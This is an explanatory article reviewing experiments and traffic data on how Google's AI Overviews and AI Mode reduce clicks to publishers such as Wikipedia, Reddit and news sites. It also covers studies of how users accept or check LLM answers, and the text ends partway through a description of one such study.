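Google shows AI Overviews more often for questions than for other searches, and people might click differently after asking a question even without an overview. Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment on ordinary Google searches in January and February 2026 to separate the effect of the overview from that of the question.

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show that they used the computer for more than paid surveys. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment, according to PPC Land. The researchers had planned for about 1,500. They excluded 19 people because they worked as raters of Google's search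 results. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan they registered before collecting data, lists the outcomes and subgroups they would examine, which left less room to pick favourable results afterwards.

Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. Software then assigned people at random to three groups. The 396 people in the control group used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. More than 95 per cent of the first two groups said afterwards they had noticed no change or were not sure, so few could have altered their behaviour to suit the experiment.

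The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an overview that the user never saw, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without an overview. The figures below come from the April 2026 version of their paper.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that produced an overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
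| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **All other searches** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An overview reduced clicks to outside sites by 38 per cent and made a zero-click search a third more likely. The outside clicks include those on the overview's own links, but Agarwal and Sen report that these links supplied only about 8 per cent of all clicks, far too few to replace the ones lost.

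The searches without an overview served as a placebo test. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so a large difference there would have meant that the two groups already had different habits. The small differences in the table are within the range of chance. Clicks on advertisements and on Google's own features, such as image results, did not detectably change either, but these were so rare that the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

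A June 2026 revision put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent and the rise in zero-click searches at 34.5 per cent. It also reported that, after the researchers swapped the two groups at the end of the first fortnight, people who now saw overviews clicked less than before and people who had stopped seeing them clicked more. This is strong evidence that the overviews themselves caused the change. Participants were free to remove the extension by the time of the swap, and about 60 per cent kept it, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

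Hiding overviews had no measurable effect on how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought its information was, or how easily they found things. Agarwal pointed out to Seufert that people answered these questions only at the end of the two weeks. Someone who saved a few seconds on a search could easily have forgotten it by then.

### Where the clicks disappeared

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. In those searches, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 when the extension hid the overview. When the overview was lower down, hiding it raised clicks only from 0.68 to 0.69. Moving every overview down the page might not restore the clicks, though, because Google chose the positions and may put overviews lower for searches in which people want a website anyway. Agarwal and Sen would have had to vary the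 position at random to find out.

The highest-ranked result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search with an overview at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 without one. The results ranked second and third also lost clicks, and those further down received few even without an overview.

In the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen also sorted searches by purpose. Informational searches, in which someone wants to know something, made up 71 per cent of the total, and 53 per cent of them produced an overview. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search. They found no clear effect for searches for a particular website or searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Overviews appeared in only 15 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second, so these estimates rest on few cases.

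Overviews reduced clicks about equally for men and women. The reduction was larger among people older than 37 (roughly 0.32 clicks per search) than among younger people (roughly 0.18). It was also larger among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools, perhaps because they were more willing to accept the summary as an answer.

### The effect on all searches

The 38 per cent applies only to searches that produce an overview. An estimate of the effect on Google's total traffic to other sites can start with 100 searches, of which 42 produce an overview, and assume that the other 58 yield 0.63 clicks each whether or not Google offers overviews.

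| | Clicks with overviews | Clicks without overviews |
|---|---|---|
| 42 searches that produce an overview | 42 × 0.38 = 16.0 | 42 × 0.61 = 25.6 |
| 58 other searches | 58 × 0.63 = 36.5 | 58 × 0.63 = 36.5 |
| Total | 52.5 | 62.2 |

The total falls by 9.7 clicks, or about 15.5 per cent. Participants' own totals give a similar result. Among those who stayed for the full two weeks, people who saw overviews made about 51 outside clicks on average, compared with about 60 for people who did not, a difference of 14.5 per cent.

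If two-thirds of searches produced an overview, the same arithmetic would give a fall of 25 per cent. That is probably too high, because Google already shows overviews for many of the informational searches where they have the most effect. Extending them to searches for a shop or a login page may reduce clicks to other websites much less.

This calculation assumes that overviews don't change the number of searches, which the experiment supports only moderately. People in the control group made 98 searches on average, and people without overviews made five fewer. That difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with overviews causing anything from about 12 fewer searches per person to about 22 more.

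Google has said that overviews lead to over 10 per cent more queries of the kinds that show them. The experiment cannot rule this out, but such an increase would not make up for the lost clicks. Without overviews, 100 searches yield 61 clicks, while 110 searches with overviews, at 0.38 clicks each, yield about 42. People would have to make about 60 per cent more of these searches for publishers as a group to get as many clicks as they would without overviews.

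### AI Mode and a second experiment

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions the user asked, so clicks per question were probably even lower.

Many people left the AI Mode group, either by removing the extension or by installing another one that forced Google to show a plain list of links. Those who stayed may have liked AI Mode more or had different things to look up, so the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. The researchers therefore treat it as exploratory.

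In August, Stephanie Wang and colleagues published the results of a similar experiment with 1,100 people, which Lazuk (2026) summarises in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches with an outside click by 8.8 percentage points, close to the 10 points Agarwal and Sen found with a different group of people.

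In Wang and colleagues' experiment, using only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points. People also had fewer but longer search sessions on Google and were 11.2 points more likely to use a rival search engine. AI Mode therefore seems to have reduced both how often people searched Google and how often they clicked. But both experiments made people use AI Mode for every search, even when they were looking for a website they already had in mind. People who choose AI Mode for complicated questions and use ordinary Search for the rest would presumably click more.

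### What two weeks on a desktop computer leave out

Agarwal and Sen observed no searches on phones. A phone has less room for links beside the summary and may show no sources until the user taps to see more, so the effect there could well differ. The study's participants were also fairly active internet users.

Two weeks is too short to show how habits develop. Sen suggested to Seufert that the loss of clicks might shrink if people learn to scroll past overviews, or grow if they move on to something like AI Mode. Google is also changing its overviews. Agarwal mentioned that it had recently announced more prominent links in them, and nobody had yet measured the effect.

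The experiment also removed overviews for a few hundred people and left the rest of the web unchanged, so it cannot show how much income publishers lose when their traffic falls or how they respond, such as by publishing less. A thousand people generate too few clicks to show which publishers lose most, or whether those with licensing deals do better.

### English, German and French Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied a single publisher, Wikipedia, over a longer period. They used the staggered release of Google's AI Overviews, which began in the United States in May 2024 and in the European Union in early 2025. Wikipedia's published monthly counts of visits to each article from search engines aren't broken down by country, so the researchers compared languages. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

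The study matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French ones, then compared visits from December 2023 through April 2024 with visits from May through December 2024. This difference-in-differences method uses the change in visits to the German or French versions to estimate how visits to the English articles would have changed without AI Overviews.

In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before May and 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3 per cent of the earlier figure. The average German article went from 624 to 557, or 89.2 per cent. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so visits to the English articles ended up about 5.5 per cent lower than if they had followed the German trend.

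The researchers' statistical model makes the same comparison while allowing for each article's usual popularity and for changes common to both languages in a given month:

expected visits = exp(article effect + month effect + β × English after April 2024)

The last term applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. For the German comparison, β is −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) is about 0.945, which matches the reported fall of 5.45 per cent. The fall in the French comparison is 4.82 per cent. These figures come from the October 2026 version. Earlier versions reported a loss of about 15 per cent, which Xu and colleagues, among others, cite. That earlier estimate is almost as large as the entire drop in English search visits in the new data, and the German edition shared most of that drop.

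The result depends on the assumption that English visits would otherwise have followed the German or French trend. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant break when they treated March 2024 as the arrival date of overviews, which supports this assumption. They also tested how far the trends could drift apart for other reasons before the result disappeared. The limit was 40 per cent of the largest change before May in the German comparison and 35 per cent in the French one. That is a fairly narrow margin for a summer when Germany hosted the European football championship and Paris the Olympics. In a comparison with Japanese articles, using data from before August 2024, the fall was 16.5 per cent. The researchers take this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience is so different, but it shows how much the estimate can vary with the language chosen.

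A loss of around 5 per cent is about 100 million visits a month, not counting any further articles those visitors would have opened through links within Wikipedia.

### Why the Wikipedia estimate is smaller

The experiment measured what happens to a search when an overview appears, while the Wikipedia study measured the change in all search visits to the English edition, many of which had no connection with overviews. Only about 40 per cent of that edition's traffic comes from the United States, and some of it comes through search engines other than Google. In 2024 Google also showed overviews for only some searches and kept changing which ones.

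A rough calculation shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose overviews affected only American readers and reduced clicks to Wikipedia by 38 per cent whenever they appeared. To produce a total fall of 5.1 per cent, the average of the German and French estimates, they would have had to appear on about a third of the American searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia (0.40 × 0.34 × 0.38 = 0.05). That is plausible for a site people use mainly to look things up. The calculation does not establish that Wikipedia loses 38 per cent of its clicks when an overview appears, because nobody knows the true share of searches affected. It also assumes that only American readers were affected, though readers in other countries began to see overviews before the end of 2024.

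Wikipedia may also be unusual. It ranks high in ordinary results, so it has many clicks to lose, but overviews cite it often. Reddit, another frequently cited site, seems to have fared differently. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that activity in Reddit communities increased with exposure to AI Overviews, more so where people discussed experiences than where they exchanged facts. The study measured comments and the number of commenters, which can both rise even if fewer people arrive from Google.

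### Pew, Ahrefs and other comparisons

Before these studies, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, which recorded the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

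Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They found that the differences remained after adjusting for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But they state that the data cannot show cause and effect, because Google chose which searches got an overview.

Pew also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after people had searched. If a page had changed in the meantime, a click on a link that was no longer there would not have counted as a click on a search result. This may be partly why Pew's click rates are so much lower than those in the experiment, where about half of searches without an overview led to an outside click. The gap between 8 and 15 per cent is therefore more informative than either figure.

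Google dismissed the Pew research for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. But the experiment suggests that a simple comparison of searches with and without an overview can be roughly right. In its control group, searches with an overview led to an average of 0.38 clicks, 40 per cent fewer than the 0.63 for other searches. Random assignment put the effect at 38 per cent, so in that sample at least, the choice of searches made little difference to the result.

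Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, estimated in April 2025 that an overview was associated with 34.5 per cent fewer clicks for the top-ranked page, and raised the figure to 58 per cent in February 2026. The experiment's estimate for the top result, a fall from 0.23 to 0.12 clicks, lies between the two. Ahrefs' figures are correlations, so the increase may partly reflect changes in the searches that produced overviews or in how people used Google generally.

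Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, compared click rates across 42 client organisations before and after overviews. On searches with overviews, click rates fell by 61 per cent between June 2024 and September 2025. Click rates on advertisements fell by 68 per cent over the same period, although the experiment found no effect on those. Something besides the overviews was probably reducing clicks and contributing to the falls Seer measured.

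The overall share of zero-click searches is a poor measure of how generated answers affect clicks, because many searches end without a click even when no such answer appears. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research company SparkToro that as many as 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches ended that way even with the AI overviews hidden.

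### Google's claim of better clicks

Google has not published an experiment of its own, though it could run one on millions of users. Liz Reid, who leads its search business, has said that the clicks that follow an AI Overview are "higher-quality", meaning that people stay longer and are more likely to buy. She has also said overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly leaves. In May 2025, Nick Fox, another Google executive, questioned studies of falling traffic and said that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

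If overviews mainly prevented bounce clicks, hiding them would bring those clicks back and lower the average quality of visits. The revised experiment tested this. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that in both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and roughly 18 per cent of visits ended within ten seconds without activity. Time spent on the sites did not differ measurably either.

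About 40 per cent of the clicks in the group without overviews were extra ones that an overview would have prevented. A large difference in quality between these visits and the others would have been easy to see in the group's overall figures. For example, if a third of the extra visits had ended within ten seconds, compared with 18 per cent of the others, the share for the whole group would have been about 24 per cent.

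Google's claim about purchases is harder to check, because the extension did not record what people bought. Google may also be referring only to clicks on links inside an overview. Sen told Seufert that his team had too few of those clicks to analyse separately and that Google might be measuring something else. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the lost visits were mostly worthless, but it does not show whether the few people who click on an overview's links are unusually valuable visitors.

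In December 2026 Google began to show site owners how many clicks they receive from its AI features. Google said that half of the sites that appear in these features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) examines a set of sites, most of which did not have a higher click-through rate in AI features. On most of the sites, click-through rates fell between the two periods compared, while their appearances in AI features rose. Wilson-Beales notes that the sites are not a fair sample of the web.

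Even a high click rate would not show that a site gains from overviews, since it might have received more clicks from the same searches without them. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that tried to measure the value of its links in those features by opting out. The site estimated that the features had supplied 21 per cent of its clicks, although its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it left. The overview still appears when a site opts out, so the estimate includes clicks gained from being cited but leaves out clicks lost because people read the summary.

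## Which publishers lose visitors and which do not

A publisher can lose many of its visits from Google and still keep most of its readers. Suppose a newspaper gets 20 per cent of its visits from Google and a recipe site gets 70 per cent. If both lose 40 per cent of those visits, the newspaper's total falls by 8 per cent and the recipe site's by 28 per cent. The newspaper might still grow if enough people start using its app.

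Real sites differ almost as widely. In November 2025, BuzzFeed said that 63 per cent of its traffic came from direct visits, its app and clicks between its own pages, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Around the same time, Reddit got about half of its traffic from Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit*.

### What publishers' figures count

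Chartbeat, a company that measures readership for publishers, has the broadest data. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Chartbeat's latest annual figure covers hundreds of publishers and shows a decline twice as steep as the previous year's. It also reports that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, gave its own figure to the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures for two American companies, Ziff Davis (which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag) and USA TODAY Co. (formerly Gannett). *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) covers the publisher of PEOPLE, Allrecipes and Investopedia.

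| | What the figure counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Ziff Davis | Unpaid visits from Google to its own sites | Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | About −37% |
| People Inc. | Visits from any source to its 19 main sites | Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | −26% |
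| USA TODAY Co. | Number of different people who visit in a month | Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | −14% |
| DMG Media | Clicks per appearance in search results | 2025 | Up to −89% |

The largest fall DMG Media reported was 89 per cent, in click-through rate, which is the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. After such a fall, a page that used to get 18 clicks per 100 appearances would get two. This does not mean that the Daily Mail lost 89 per cent of its visitors, or even 89 per cent of those from Google. DMG Media was also making its case to a regulator, which gave it a reason to choose a striking example. Digital Content Next, an American trade association, found much smaller losses of Google traffic among 19 of its members in May and June 2025, ranging from 1 to 25 per cent.

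Ziff Davis and Chartbeat count nearly the same thing and report similar losses. Ziff Davis had already lost about 23 per cent of these visits a year earlier, so after both falls it had just under half the original number (0.77 × 0.63 = 0.49).

People Inc.'s figure of 26 per cent covers visits from every source, so its visits from Google probably fell by more. The company blamed the fall mainly on AI search and put the "penetration" of AI Overviews at 82 per cent, presumably meaning the share of its search terms that produce one. That is about twice the rate in Agarwal and Sen's sample of ordinary searches. People ask many questions about recipes, health and personal finance, and AI Overviews appear most often for questions.

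### Other causes of falling traffic

None of these figures isolates the effect of generated answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks across all searches by roughly 15 per cent, and publishers had presumably lost some of those clicks before July 2025. AI Overviews alone cannot explain a further fall of 40 per cent in one year, unless they reduce clicks to these publishers much more than to other websites. AI Mode may account for some of the difference.

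Google also makes major changes to how it ranks pages, known as core updates, which raise some sites and lower others. It released one in August 2024. In June 2026 it began to enforce a policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. USA TODAY Co. cited this policy, fewer visits from search and the loss of an advertising partner as reasons for a 32 per cent fall in part of its advertising revenue.

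Visits from sources other than Google have fallen too. Library Learning Space (2026) reports Chartbeat data in which visits from Google Search had fallen by 21 per cent since May 2023, and visits from Google Discover, a feed of articles on phones, by 18 per cent. Visits from all outside sources combined had fallen by 24 per cent, so visits from other sources must have fallen more than those from Google. Social media probably account for much of that decline, since Rondina and colleagues also mention an earlier fall in visits from social media.

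The same data suggest that the losses from search came late. According to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent in the year to November 2025. If the total fall since May 2023 was only 21 per cent, these visits must have risen by about 18 per cent between May 2023 and November 2024. The American presidential election probably raised visits in November 2024, which would make the later fall look larger.

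Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports a similar pattern for 565 British and American news sites. Search, including Discover, supplied 15.5 per cent of their referrals in January 2019 and 19 per cent in July 2025. The share from search can rise because other sources shrink, so this increase does not necessarily contradict the publishers who complained of losses. Chartbeat's releases cover different groups of sites, so multiplying their percentages together would not give a reliable long-term trend.

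### Direct visits to newspapers

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) uses Semrush estimates to track how visits to 30 newspaper sites changed by source, including direct visits and organic search. Before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, the decline was mostly in direct visits, while visits from search remained broadly stable. After the launch, both fell.

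A separate analysis of Similarweb data dates the first decline in daily visits to early 2023. The researchers removed weekly and seasonal patterns, then used an algorithm to find the dates when the average shifted. ChatGPT had been public for only a few months and could not look up the day's news, so many of the newspaper readers who left then probably had other reasons.

The later fall in search visits fits the arrival of AI Overviews, but the core update came only three months after the launch, and this part of the study has no comparison group to separate their effects. Direct visits are also an imprecise category, because analytics software commonly counts visits as direct when it cannot identify their source.

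Sites other than newspapers have also lost visits. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) reports a SparkToro estimate that visits to the million busiest websites fell by 12.2 per cent between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. The number of people online rose by 24 per cent, so visits per person fell by 29 per cent. AI answers are one possible cause. People may also have moved to apps, the pandemic may have inflated the 2022 figure, and a revision to the estimated number of users could have affected the result.

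### Small publishers

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search visits. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* gives Chartbeat's figures by publisher size.

| Daily page views | Change in visits from search over two years |
|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | −60% |
| 10,000–100,000 | −47% |
| More than 100,000 | −22% |

Padilla and colleagues found a similar pattern of losses on less visited sites after people adopted chatbots. A large newspaper has readers who search for it by name, and Agarwal and Sen found that searches for a particular website seldom produce an AI Overview. A small site about houseplants depends more on people who ask questions that an AI Overview can often answer, such as why a plant's leaves are turning yellow.

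Part of the difference may come from how Chartbeat sorted the sites by size. If it used page views at the end of the two years, a site that fell from 15,000 a day to 6,000 would count as small because it had lost traffic. Sorting by page views at the start would avoid this. The sites are also Chartbeat's customers, and small publishers that pay for its software may differ from the many that do not.

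Changes in search traffic also vary by region. PPC Land's *Southeast Asia publishers lose 5% of search traffic as Africa gains* reports that the share of page views from search fell by five percentage points in Southeast Asia, southern Europe and Latin America between the first and second quarters of 2026. In Africa it rose from 41 to 48 per cent. African publishers have gained from search so far, but they would also lose more visitors if people there began to click less.

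### Le Monde after the French launch

France received AI Overviews later than most countries, which makes its newspapers a useful test. *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that the newspaper's audience had not dropped since the launch. The feature was not yet available in France in March, so Le Monde's statement covers six months at most, much of it in summer.

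Southern also points out that Le Monde's app traffic and number of subscribers complicate the result. A newspaper that gets 30 of every 100 visits from Google could lose ten of those and gain ten through its app. Its total visits would be unchanged, although it had lost a third of its visits from search. Finding out whether AI Overviews affected Le Monde would require data on its search visits alone, preferably compared with those of a similar newspaper in a country where Google changed nothing at the time.

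The statement is still evidence that a newspaper can keep its audience after AI Overviews arrive, at least for a few months. Whether Le Monde avoided the loss or made up for it elsewhere matters to other publishers, because few have a popular app and a growing number of subscribers.

### More comments on Reddit

The best evidence that a site can gain from AI Overviews comes from Reddit. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary results but doesn't allow AI Overviews to cite them. Zhang and colleagues used this rule to compare 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones, before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries on 15 August 2024.

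General communities, which had averaged 105 comments a day, gained 12.6 a day, or 12 per cent, relative to the adult communities in the period to July 2025. The number of people commenting rose by almost the same proportion, which suggests that new people joined the discussions. Comments rose by 56 per cent in communities with between 239 and 2,080 subscribers, compared with 10 per cent in the largest.

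Zhang and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A summary that names the capital of France leaves the reader with no reason to visit a page about it. But someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may see a Reddit discussion cited and want to read all of it. To test the idea, they had a language model sort communities into those centred on facts and those centred on experience. The experience communities gained 17.6 comments a day and the fact communities 7.7. Because these are absolute increases, the gap may partly reflect busier discussions in the experience communities to begin with.

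A more serious weakness in the main result is that Google released a core update in August 2024, the same month as the international launch of AI Overviews. If the update raised Reddit's general communities in ordinary search results more than its adult ones, the comparison would wrongly attribute the gain to AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues checked an earlier core update, from March 2024, but that does not rule out an effect from the August one. The result for comments also has a fairly narrow margin for error, since it loses statistical significance if the two groups' trends diverged for other reasons by more than 30 per cent of the largest shift seen before August 2024.

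After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the extra increase in comments for communities centred on experience disappeared, and the extra increase in commenters fell by 59 per cent. Readers who can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode may have less need to join a discussion. On these estimates, both kinds of community still had between four and five more comments a day than they would have had without AI Overviews.

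### Fewer visitors to Reddit

Most people who find a forum through a search engine read it without writing anything, so more comments do not necessarily mean more visitors. Reddit reported that its visits from search were flat in late 2025, and Reuters' *Reddit flags volatile search referrals as US user growth slows* (2026) described them as volatile in July. In October the company told shareholders that these visits had fallen "meaningfully" during the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (2026). Reddit warned that its 130 million daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year.

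Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, connects the fall with Google's AI features. He said that AI Mode "does not drive traffic" (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). The company plans to test a version of the site that requires a login. Huffman's explanation fits what Zhang and colleagues found after the launch of AI Mode, but their data end in December 2025, before visits fell. Reddit is therefore a poor example of a site that AI search cannot harm, although it may well have gained from it at first.

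### What may protect a publisher

Being cited often seems to protect publishers only weakly. Ziff Davis's pages appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, yet its visits from Google fell by more than a third. AI Overviews also cite Wikipedia often, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the overviews reduced visits to its English edition. Both might have lost more visits without the citations.

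Readers who are in the habit of visiting a site do not need Google to find it, which is probably the main advantage of a newspaper with a popular app. But the fall in direct visits to the 30 newspapers shows that people can lose the habit, and publishers may find it harder to win new regular readers if fewer people find their articles through search.

Subscriptions and accounts protect income better than visitor numbers. Reddit's advertising revenue grew by 54 per cent in the quarter that its search visits fell, and people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80 per cent of what it earns from its audience. Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., called visitors from search the lowest-value users in terms of advertising rates. Publishers can also earn money without visits. People Inc.'s digital revenue rose by 2 per cent despite its lost traffic, because licensing income from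 Apple News, AI companies and other partners grew by 49 per cent.

Some material is harder to replace with a summary. Someone who wants to argue about a football match needs other people to argue with, and a short answer can't replace a long investigation that someone wants to read. A summary can easily replace a page that says how long cooked rice keeps. The Reddit study supports this distinction, but it also suggests that what is hard to replace changes with the product, since AI Mode removed much of the advantage that discussions had under AI Overviews.

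### Visits from chat assistants

Chat assistants send publishers few visitors. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). All chatbots together still supplied less than 1 per cent of publishers' page views. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* cites Chartbeat data in which ChatGPT supplied 0.02 per cent of traffic to more than 2,500 websites, and Perplexity a tenth of that.

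At that rate, a site with a million page views a month gets about 200 from ChatGPT. If search had supplied 200,000 and fell by a third, the site would lose about 67,000, and visits from ChatGPT would have to multiply by more than 300 to make up for it. The true number from ChatGPT may be somewhat higher, because when a reader opens a link from an app, the site may not see where they came from and may count the visit as direct. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only 2,000, far fewer than the 67,000 lost from search.

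Another measure is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch from websites divided by the number of visitors its services send back. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, publishes this ratio for individual AI companies and search engines. It can observe both crawling and referrals on its customers' sites, but it also sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it benefits when publishers worry about them.

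The ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent is a reasonable measure of how one-sided the exchange is, but a bad one for how many visits a publisher has lost, because it also depends on how much the company crawls. If a crawler fetches 10,000 pages from a site to train a model and the company's assistant sends the site ten visitors, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. The ratio doubles if the company fetches the same pages again the next month to check for changes, although nobody has received another answer from them. It falls if the company crawls less and sends the same ten visitors.

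### What Google's performance report leaves out

Publishers can now see how often their sites appear in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, using a generative AI report in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) links Ziff Davis's 2.7 billion appearances to this report. The company's chief executive, Vivek Shah, said the number was close to ten times the clicks it received from Google Search.

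The clicks came from all of Google Search, including pages with no generated answer, while the appearances came only from the AI features, so we can't conclude that one appearance in ten led to a click. An appearance also doesn't mean that anybody noticed the link. Google added clicks from AI features to its reporting in December 2026, so site owners can now make a better comparison than Shah could in November.

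A report that counts a newspaper's appearances in AI Overviews does not show the clicks the newspaper lost. If an overview cites a rival and appears above the newspaper's ordinary link, the newspaper may lose a reader without having an appearance to count. If the overview does cite the newspaper, the report still omits the clicks lost to the summary and any uncredited use of the newspaper's reporting.

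Google's Liz Reid has said that the total volume of clicks to websites remains "relatively stable". Even if that is correct, recipe sites and small publishers could be losing many clicks while other sites gain them, and each publisher can see only its own traffic.

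## What users read, check and learn

When someone reads a generated answer instead of visiting a publisher's page, they may only save time, or they may miss a correction or a chance to understand the subject. Traffic figures can't distinguish these cases. Agarwal and Sen's participants were just as satisfied with Google when the extension hid AI Overviews, but people can be satisfied with an answer that is wrong or that they soon forget. Other researchers have therefore randomly assigned people to complete tasks with a search engine or a language model, and measured what they did and learned.

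### Speed and errors

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants picked whichever of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI model available to outside developers when the experiment ran in spring 2023. The GPT-3.5 tool answered in prose, gave no links and could not refer back to earlier questions.

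The researchers chose the last task because the model tended to get it wrong. It gave one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the instructions specified seats down, so the roomier of the two SUVs appeared to have less space.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
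| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The difference on the first four tasks could be due to chance. On the last one, 27 of the tool's 51 users chose the wrong vehicle, all after the tool gave them a wrong answer. Nobody looked up the vehicle or the measurement again after seeing the wrong figure. Most of those who chose wrongly after a single query had pasted in the researchers' question, while people who rephrased it tended to get a correct answer. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so the people who chose wrongly probably didn't know they had.

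How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious the consequences are. If one task in ten were as hard as the last one, the tool's users would choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time and search engine users about 92 per cent. Many people would accept that lower accuracy to compare cars in half the time, but not to check the dose of a medicine.

Another experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested a warning that marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the hard task, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red marks, and 58 per cent when the tool also marked the more probable measurements in green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. However, the researchers had arranged for the wrong measurements to have low probabilities and for a second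 query to return the right ones. A real system can give a wrong measurement a high probability, so these results are close to the best that such a warning could achieve.

Both models are now obsolete, and neither tool looked anything up on the web. The 47 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often current answer engines mislead people. Readers' failure to recheck a wrong figure may last longer, because it depends on them as well as the model. If errors become rarer, people will have even less reason to look for them.

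The time saved also depends on the task. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to learn about a debated topic using either a search engine or a chatbot running on the newer GPT-5 mini. Those using the chatbot spent longer than those using the search engine. Exploring a debate has no clear end point, unlike comparing two cars, so users can keep asking questions.

### Opening the sources

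Readers can catch some errors by opening an answer's sources, if it has any. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether the way a chat tool displays its sources affects how people use them. The researchers asked 394 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay about it. They asked each person to send at least four messages to the tool, which ran on sonar-pro, a Perplexity model that searches the web.

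One group saw no sources. The other four saw the same details for each source (its title, website and a short extract) in different places:

- in a list that opened when the user clicked a button
- on a card that appeared when the pointer rested on a citation
- on cards below each answer
- on cards in a sidebar, level with the sentences that cited them

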